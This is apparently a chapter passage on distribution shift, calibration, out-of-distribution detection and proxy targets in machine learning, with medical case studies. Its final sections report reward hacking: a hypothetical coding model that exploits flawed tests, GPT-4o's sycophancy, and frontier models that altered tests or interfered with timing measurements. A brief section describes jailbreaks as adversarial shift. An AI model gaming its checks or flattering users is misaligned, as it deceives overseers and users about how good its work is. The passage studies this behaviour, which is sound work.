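Gardner and colleagues' results seem to point to a different cause. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting whether pupils will answer the next question correctly, where accuracy fell 34 points when the model moved to new schools. Accuracy before the shift and the change in class frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after it. Label shift could produce this correlation, but so could a change in P(y | x), because P(y) is the average of P(y | x) over all inputs and usually changes with it. Methods designed to withstand label shift did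 not remove the pattern, which suggests that another cause was involved. Both groups concentrated on cases with a clear loss, so neither result shows how often deployed models encounter a harmful shift.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025) expanded the same study to eight datasets and 45 methods, and changes in P(y | x) were still the most common kind of shift. Many of the methods came from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among a set of distributions near the training data. These methods did no better than ordinary training.

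### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Medical images can undergo all three shifts at once. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A classifier trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

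Much of the joint classifier's AUROC of 0.931 reflected which hospital an image came from rather than what the lungs showed. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Within the individual hospital systems, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.805 for one and 0.733 for the other.

A network can exploit this difference because X-rays contain clues to where they were taken. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was correct on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the system.

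They then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two systems. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both systems had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who relied on held-out data would therefore have chosen the model that performed worse in Indiana.

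Calibration changed even more. The ideal slope on a plot of actual against predicted pneumonia rates is 1. The slope was 0.047 when the classifier was moved from Mount Sinai to NIH, and 10.4 in the other direction.

Some of these differences may come from the labels. At Mount Sinai, an image was labeled positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two systems. In that sense P(y | x) had changed as well. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its results are imprecise. Classifiers trained on a single system did not do significantly worse there than on images from their own system.

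### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case in deployment is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. An outside evaluation in 2021 found an AUROC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 across evaluations.

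Shift explains only part of this. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that the model used antibiotics as a predictor and that its original labels did not follow clinical criteria. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alarm that follows the prescription adds little.

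Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues studied it across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Correct alarms at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
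| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version was better than the first at every site, but a threshold chosen at one site does not carry over to another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Different sepsis rates cannot be the whole reason, because they alone would not change the AUROC, and the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites when tested on the same patients as the second. Wong and colleagues suggest that large referral hospitals have more complicated patients, and that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay.

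The pneumonia classifiers and the first sepsis model performed worse in new places, but this was hard to see because their scores stayed in the usual range. A hospital could detect the problem only by comparing the scores with diagnoses, which many hospitals never do. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis model in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

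### Confidence as the shift grows

When inputs change, a model's confidence can fall, but often by less than its accuracy does. In the standard experiment, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, made with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger, for every method of estimating confidence they tested.

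The table gives the expected calibration error for three of the methods. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted probability | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
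| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, became less effective as image quality fell. On ad-click data in which Ovadia and colleagues had randomly replaced some entries, it raised the median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles held up best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. In a test on newsgroup posts, only ensembles were consistently less certain about posts from topics outside the training set. Wholly unfamiliar kinds of input are a harder problem, and most methods were confident about those too.

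These networks date from 2019, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found the decline less pronounced in newer image classifiers. Confidence therefore gives a partial warning under covariate shift, and the strength of that warning depends on the model and the method.

### Shifts that an opponent chooses

For a language model, adversarial inputs include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get it to help with something it was trained to refuse. Plaut counts jailbreaks as a form of distribution shift, since refusal training protects people only if it generalises to prompts written to defeat it. Under a natural shift, a model that fails on one in a thousand new inputs may be good enough, but an opponent can search for an input that causes a failure and use it repeatedly. An opponent who can see the model's confidence can also look for failures where confidence stays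 high, and a confidence threshold offers little protection against these. Average accuracy and average calibration are therefore poor guides to this risk.

### Larger models and broader training data

The most direct remedy for covariate shift is to train on broader data, which covers more of the inputs a model will receive. Plaut cites a 2021 experiment by Kärkkäinen and Joo in which face classifiers trained mostly on white faces did poorly on non-white faces. The same architecture trained on a racially balanced set did better overall and was more consistent across groups. In the pneumonia study, classifiers trained on NIH or Mount Sinai images alone had AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.756 on Indiana images. Training on both raised this to 0.815, though the gain is uncertain because Indiana had so few cases.

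Increasing model size alone has helped less. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their networks and saw no improvement in accuracy or calibration under moderate to strong distortion. Language models have since become much larger and learn from far more varied text, but Plaut cites work from 2025 in which models of all sizes still did worse under distribution shift in a wide range of settings. A larger model may make fewer mistakes than a smaller one both before and after a shift, yet still be less accurate after the shift than before it.

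When P(y | x) changes, a larger model can help if its training data covered something that the inputs leave out. A language model's training text may describe wages in Puerto Rico, for instance, although a census form does not mention them. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 7,650 shifts between US states. They wrote out each person's census record as text, used a language model with 7 billion parameters to turn it into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers.

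Among the moves between states with a clear winner, this approach, which draws on stronger general knowledge, beat all methods that used the plain records in 85% of cases for income but only 45% for public health insurance. Zeng and colleagues then adjusted the small network using data from 32 people in the new state whose correct answers they knew, and used another 32 to choose its settings. The share for insurance rose to 56%. Performance on that task improved by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all moves and 5.4 points over the 500 worst, where the relation between the records and the correct answers had changed most.

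Every site fine-tuned the second sepsis model on its own outcome data, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how well it would have done without that step. The model also differed from the first in other ways. Better models and broader data improve classical robustness, but scaling alone will not eliminate the errors caused by a change in P(y | x). A model trained without outcomes from a new hospital has no direct evidence of how they differ from those in its training data.

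## Why confidence scores miss unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on cats and dogs has no correct label to give a photograph of an airplane, whereas a pneumonia classifier moved to a new hospital still has one for every X-ray. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls the airplane case a semantic shift, because the input belongs to a class missing from the training data. Higher accuracy on cats and dogs cannot help. The system has to recognise that the input is unfamiliar and abstain, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Most detectors use the classifier's own outputs or internal values, and on common tests they often accept more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

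### Score and threshold

In an ordinary trained classifier, the next-to-last layer turns an input x into a list of numbers, the features e(x), and the last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for plane, cat and truck give a probability of about 94% for plane.

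The developers then choose a score that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), here 0.94. Another common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the features. The developers compute the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The score of a new input is

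s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

With only one feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations to the nearest class average, with a minus sign.

The last step is to set a threshold, usually the value that 95% of familiar inputs exceed. The system classifies inputs that score above it and hands over the rest. The false-positive rate at 95% (FPR@95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also score above the threshold. It is 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for one that scores at random. The AUROC here is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one.

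AUROC and the error rate at a fixed threshold can give quite different impressions of a detector. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a detector called ODIN on a classifier of small pictures. Its AUROC was 0.90 on photographs of house numbers, but at the 95% threshold it accepted 51% of them, compared with only 4% of pictures from a reduced version of ImageNet. Another detector, SNGP, accepted 5% of the house numbers and 14% of the ImageNet pictures, so which detector was better depended on the unfamiliar images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also warn that some papers use "false positive" to mean a familiar input that the detector flags, rather than an unfamiliar one that it accepts.

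### What the two scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different source. The MSP measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class over the others, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the input's features are. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can be confident that an airplane is one or the other if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

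*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) illustrates the problem with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) using an example whose input is a single number, x. Two equally common classes have normal distributions with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. The probability of the more likely class is then 1/(1 + e^(−4|x|)), which keeps rising as x moves away from all the data.

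| Input x | Density of the training data | MSP | Squared distance to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 99.97% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.054 | 50% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.002 | over 99.99% | 9 |

Any MSP threshold that rejects the input 5 also rejects 0, although training data are about 24 times as dense at 0 as at 5. The distance ranks the three inputs correctly, but only because the unfamiliar input is far from both classes. The features of a real network may not preserve that separation.

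Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of test pictures correctly. The features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because training had not required it to tell the two animals apart. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In a similar test, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

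To see how much of the error a better score could remove, researchers trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using the model's features. This "oracle" estimates the best achievable result because it trains on unfamiliar images, which a real detector cannot access, although a nonlinear classifier might do better. Even the oracle made errors on difficult image sets, so some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images was missing from the features or hard to extract.

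Much of the remaining error came from features irrelevant to the comparison. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the researchers needed unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

### Results on ImageNet and on text

The same problems appear in large classifiers. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three sets of unfamiliar images: objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, textures, and wild plants and animals. The MSP's FPR@95 averaged 66.5%, and three other scores computed from the logits also averaged over 60%. If 200 out of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR@95 of 66.5% would flag 67 of them, along with 490 familiar images. The classifier would label the other 133 as if they were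 familiar.

Some familiar images also get low scores. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the model divides its probability among several correct labels. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate only these photographs from images of unfamiliar objects, the AUROC was about 0.6. This is a failure of OOD detection, but it matters less if the goal is only to avoid mistakes, since a person may reasonably want to check ambiguous photographs too.

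One test used a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its FPR@95 was about 95% on sentence pairs from image captions, which is no better than random scoring. However, those pairs have the same three possible labels, so the model could still classify many of them correctly. On pairs from a different task, based on questions about Wikipedia, its FPR@95 was between 83% and 88%.

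### Training on a narrow range of images

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain Feature Collapse* that models trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at a threshold set to accept 95% of medical images. Because every training image was medical, a feature that identified an image as medical could not help the models distinguish one disease from another. Yang and colleagues prove that a network will discard such features completely if it keeps only the information needed to predict its labels. Real networks keep more information than that, which may be why the figure was 53% rather than 95%.

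Networks pretrained on varied images keep this information. Using frozen features from such a network, a detector that compares each input with the nearest training images accepted only 0.9% of inputs from outside the domain. But it accepted 79.7% of unfamiliar inputs from inside the domain, such as a new class of medical image, because general features did not separate the specialised classes well. Yang and colleagues therefore use two filters. The first uses the pretrained features to reject inputs from outside the domain, and the second uses the specialised classifier's features to check the rest. The second filter still has the weaknesses that Li and colleagues describe.

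### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Epistemic uncertainty may seem the right quantity to measure instead of confidence. Ensembles and Bayesian methods would flag an input when parameter settings that fit the training data give different predictions for it. Bayesian methods represent the possible settings with a distribution over the model's parameters, called the posterior.

Li and colleagues object that this disagreement is still about which known label to give. With more familiar data, the posterior narrows and the disagreement shrinks, but training a model on ten million cats and dogs instead of ten thousand doesn't make airplanes any more familiar. They tested this with a three-class model in which only the last layer had uncertain parameters. With more training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a single fixed model.

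The experiment is less conclusive for ensembles of whole networks. Their members can learn different features and may disagree on unfamiliar inputs even when they agree on all familiar data. This may be why ensembles did best on the unfamiliar newsgroup topics of Ovadia and colleagues. But if the members all learned to separate cats from trucks by the same features, they could all confidently call a dog a cat.

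### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also collect some unfamiliar inputs and train the classifier to be uncertain about them. This is called outlier exposure, and it adds a second term to the training loss:

L = E_in[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + α · E_out[ ℓ(f(x′), u) ]

The first term is the usual loss on familiar inputs x with labels y. The second term, weighted by α, is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, u, on the outliers x′.

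Li and colleagues trained a network in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. It became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar images, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on distorted pictures and pictures from other collections, which still belonged to the ten categories. The network had learned to be unsure about a wide range of unusual images, including many that it could otherwise have classified correctly.

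A separate "none of these" class has a similar weakness. In another of their experiments, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "none of these" examples were cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) cites earlier work in which the advantage of outlier exposure fades as the benchmark grows, and notes that a rule fitted to one kind of unfamiliar data has no general guarantee of working on another.

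Developers of self-driving cars cannot list everything that may turn up on a road. In October 2026, Tesla's chief executive said that reliably detecting pets at night was the main obstacle to extending the company's robotaxi service in Austin, according to *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026).

### Models of the data itself

How likely an input is to be unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x). A generative model that learns the distribution of the inputs estimates only the denominator, p(x), so rejecting inputs with a low p(x) can miss unfamiliar ones.

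In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and unfamiliar data follow one with a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data, with its mean at 0, treats values far from 0 in either direction as unfamiliar, even though large negative values are almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model with its mean far below 0 fits the familiar data very badly, but it ranks lower values as more familiar and so reaches an AUROC of 0.92, the highest possible for these two distributions.

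Density also depends on how finely the model divides the data. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in a dataset that has 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. Each breed of dog is then a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model of breeds would assign every dog a much lower density than any cat. This difference wouldn't help detect animals that are neither cats nor dogs.

Better density models have not reliably made better detectors. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a model of ImageNet features, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar objects. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet was reasonably good at identifying photographs of wild species as unfamiliar but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

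### What larger models and better methods improve

Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on large, varied collections helps. The FPR@95 of the MSP on unfamiliar objects was 83% for ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% for ViT-G/14, a large one pretrained on images from the internet. Using the highest logit as the score lowered the large network's rate to 45%. Some pretrained models had already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes, which helps in use but also makes the test easier. The oracle still had an error of more than 5% with the large network's features, and that error fell only slowly with scale.

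Higher accuracy does not reliably mean better detection of unfamiliar inputs either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one network architecture. As accuracy on familiar images increased, average detection performance first rose and then fell.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 655 images that ImageNet's annotators had put in one of its classes by mistake, such as a small fish labelled as an electric ray. The best classifier trained on ImageNet labels, which had a 7-billion-parameter network, reached an FPR@95 of 64.4%, and no combination of model and detector got below 51%. These images are much harder than most unfamiliar inputs because people had already mislabelled them. One of the strongest models had an FPR@95 3.8 times lower on NINCO, an older benchmark.

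Other work tries to use more of the classifier's output than its top score. Denipitiyage and colleagues observe that a real dog usually also gets fairly high scores for wolf and coyote, so an image that scores high for dog but low for those two may not be a dog. Their method trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities and ranking of all classes for each image. On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the FPR@95 compared with ordinary training, without the loss of accuracy that an earlier ranking method had caused. The other classes' scores can therefore help identify unfamiliar inputs that the top score misses, although a classifier with only three classes provides much less ranking information.

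Results also vary by field. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict material properties. Even with the best distance-based detector chosen for each setting, the average AUROC was only 0.553. Using the detectors to decide which predictions to withhold closed at most 37% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly.

### A response to the argument

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and warns that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, far below chance. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but they were in both the classifier's training data and the data used to fit the detector, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the AUROC rose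 to 0.911.

With the tests corrected, the results mostly support Li and colleagues. In 19 settings, a linear classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched that performance. The model's responses contained the necessary information, but the detectors could not isolate the relevant part of it.

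### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Theorists have studied when any method could detect unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call this task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible as the amount of familiar training data grows, whichever of the permitted kinds of unfamiliar data it is later tested on.

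An algorithm trained only on familiar data cannot, in general, learn the best rule for detecting unfamiliar data if the same input can come from either source. The best rule accepts that input when unfamiliar data are rare and rejects it when they are common. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose the right rule for both. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable when the two sources never overlap, because the familiar examples do not determine where the boundary lies.

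They also found that detection is learnable for images whose labels and styles clearly differ from the familiar ones. They concluded that different situations need different algorithms. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to the AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and reached the same conclusion.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have properties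 of this kind. The guarantee does not cover the dogs shown to the airplane, cat and truck classifier if distance is measured in the classifier's features, because the dogs lie among the cats there.

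## When the system is trained toward the wrong target

A model can fail on familiar inputs, without losing accuracy or calibration, because its developers trained it toward the wrong target. They rarely have a record of what they care about, such as how much care a patient needs or whether a program does what its user wanted. Instead they train on a proxy, such as the patient's medical bills or the number of tests the program passes, so the model's confidence is about the proxy.

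### What a calibrated score for a proxy leaves open

Let C be the proxy and N the wanted outcome, each either 1 or 0. Suppose training has succeeded completely, so that the model's score for an input x is exactly p = P(C = 1 | x). The chance of the wanted outcome is then

P(N = 1 | x) = p · P(N = 1 | C = 1, x) + (1 − p) · P(N = 1 | C = 0, x)

The model supplies only p. The other two probabilities on the right describe how the proxy and the wanted outcome are related, and either can be anything from 0 to 1. Unless we know something about them, a proxy score of 40% or 99% is compatible with any chance of the wanted outcome.

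Suppose C means high medical bills next year and N means a need for extra care. Two patients each have a 40% chance of high bills, but one has trouble getting to a doctor and may have low bills despite being quite ill.

| Patient | Chance of high bills | Chance of need if bills are high | Chance of need if bills are low | Overall chance of need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy access to care | 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% |
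| Poor access to care | 40% | 90% | 50% | 66% |

The score correctly forecasts bills for both patients. No threshold on the score can separate them. More billing data would not help, because the model's estimate of p is already exact and it has no epistemic uncertainty about C. For the same reason, the members of an ensemble trained on bills would all make the same prediction.

The model can also be confident about the proxy when the outcome of interest is highly uncertain. If patients with a particular kind of record are 99% likely to have high bills but only half of them need extra care, the model will give them scores close to the maximum, and those scores will be almost useless for telling which of them need it.

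Somebody has to measure N in at least some cases to find the missing probabilities. The same remedy applies when P(y | x) differs between two hospitals, but a hospital that installs a model from elsewhere has an obvious reason to check it. When the target is wrong, the relation between the proxy and the wanted outcome can be the same in training and in use, so no change would prompt a check.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

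*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' later health records, which outsiders seldom get for a deployed system.

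The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. Health systems treated the result as a measure of need. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, doctors received some background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

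Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and found that the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness in Black patients. The score understated their illness because it predicted cost, and the health system spent $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to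 barriers such as transport and time off work, and to lower trust in doctors. A more accurate forecast of cost would have reproduced this difference in spending more closely.

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

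| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well by the usual standards, so a developer who looked only at overall performance would have had little reason to reject the cost model.

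The study's better-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of the top group, measure the size of the disparity in the original scores. The researchers started with the original algorithm's top group and replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. A hospital would not get the same result by training on a new target.

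Doctors in the study had more information than the score, but they corrected only a small part of the problem caused by ranking patients on predicted cost. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, and 29.2% if those with the worst predicted health had been enrolled. Practical obstacles to enrolment may be part of the reason the correction was so small. Doctors could not have used a confidence score to find the patients who needed a second look, because the cost forecasts for patients ranked too low were not especially uncertain.

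The repair was comparatively simple and left the model's inputs and training procedure unchanged. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

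The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it relies on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that no single measure captures health. Their comparison with laboratory results was useful because it gave evidence about need that did not depend on spending.

### Accurate predictions that make patients worse off

Predicting the right outcome is still not enough if the decision depends on something else. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how much difference it would make, but an ordinary prediction model estimates how the patient will fare if treatment is decided the way it was when the data were collected.

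In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients a burdensome treatment, so it reserves radiotherapy for those most likely to survive six months. Its model predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

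Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy doesn't affect survival in the first group but raises it from 20% to 40% in the second.

| | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Six-month survival, fast-growing | Survivors out of 200 | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70% | 40% | 110 | 0.65 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 70% | 20% | 90 | 0.75 |

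The hospital withholds treatment from patients with a bad forecast, and twenty more patients die. This widens the gap in outcomes between these patients and the rest, so the model's AUROC, which measures how well it tells survivors from non-survivors, rises. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better than before.

This change does worsen the model's calibration. The model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% of them now survive. A beneficial change would also worsen calibration. If doctors respond to heart attack warnings by prescribing a drug that prevents many of the attacks, the model's forecasts will be too high because the warnings worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model of this kind is calibrated both before and after deployment, then it changed treatment only for patients for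 whom the treatment makes no difference. Good calibration after deployment can therefore mean that the model did not improve outcomes.

Refitting the model would remove even this warning. A new version trained on the later records would predict a 20% chance for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would be correct under the new policy and would seem to justify it.

The proofs assume that the model uses one binary feature and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, deploying a model also sometimes harmed patients while its AUROC stayed stable or rose. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring patient outcomes directly, by randomly assigning groups of caregivers to work with or without the model and comparing the results.

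### From predicting a proxy to maximising it

A model that predicts medical costs does not affect how cost relates to need, but a system that chooses its outputs to get a high score can change how well the proxy tracks the wanted outcome. Reinforcement learning produces such systems because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the most reward.

Suppose a coding model writes 10,000 programs and is rewarded for each one that passes a set of tests. At first, 1,000 programs pass because they work and 10 pass because of a flaw in the tests. About 99% of the passing programs work, so the tests look like an excellent proxy. Training then reinforces both kinds of passing program. If exploiting the flaw is easier than solving the harder tasks, the model may end up writing 5,000 programs that work and 5,000 that rely on the flaw. All 10,000 now pass, so a model that reports 100% confidence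 that its programs will pass is perfectly calibrated, even though only half of them work.

In the earlier notation, training has lowered P(N = 1 | C = 1, x) from 99% to 50%. A developer who checked the tests on the early programs would have measured this probability correctly for those programs but overestimated it for the later ones.

The coding model, like the cleaning robot that switches off its camera, exploits errors in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. Goal misgeneralisation shows only in a new situation, but reward hacking earns a high reward during training, so further training tends to strengthen it.

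More capable systems can be better at exploiting a flawed reward. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in four simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards. They varied the size of the agents' networks, how long the agents trained, how finely they could control their actions and how accurately they could observe their surroundings. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse by the measure the designers cared about.

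In one environment, cars merged onto a motorway and the reward was the average speed of all cars, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small networks let a car merge, but larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road, which left it stuck but kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast. The switch was sudden, so tests on smaller versions of the agent would have given little warning of it. This is a problem for developers who extrapolate from earlier models.

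### Ratings from users and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users and endorsed doubtful plans. According to OpenAI, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

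A user's approval of an answer is a natural proxy for its usefulness, but people also approve of flattery. Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The trial could not reveal the model's sycophancy because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the good test and trial results.

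Unlike in the coding example, the model did not need to find a flaw in any software. The ratings were genuine, and the model got better at earning them. The inputs were also familiar.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

Coding tasks make reward hacking easier to study, because researchers can read what the agent did and check whether the program works. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* collects several examples from 2025. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet change the tests its program was supposed to pass. OpenAI's o3 obtained answers the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with how its program's speed was measured. Early in training, when the reward rules were still imperfect, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote placeholder text instead of its reasoning.

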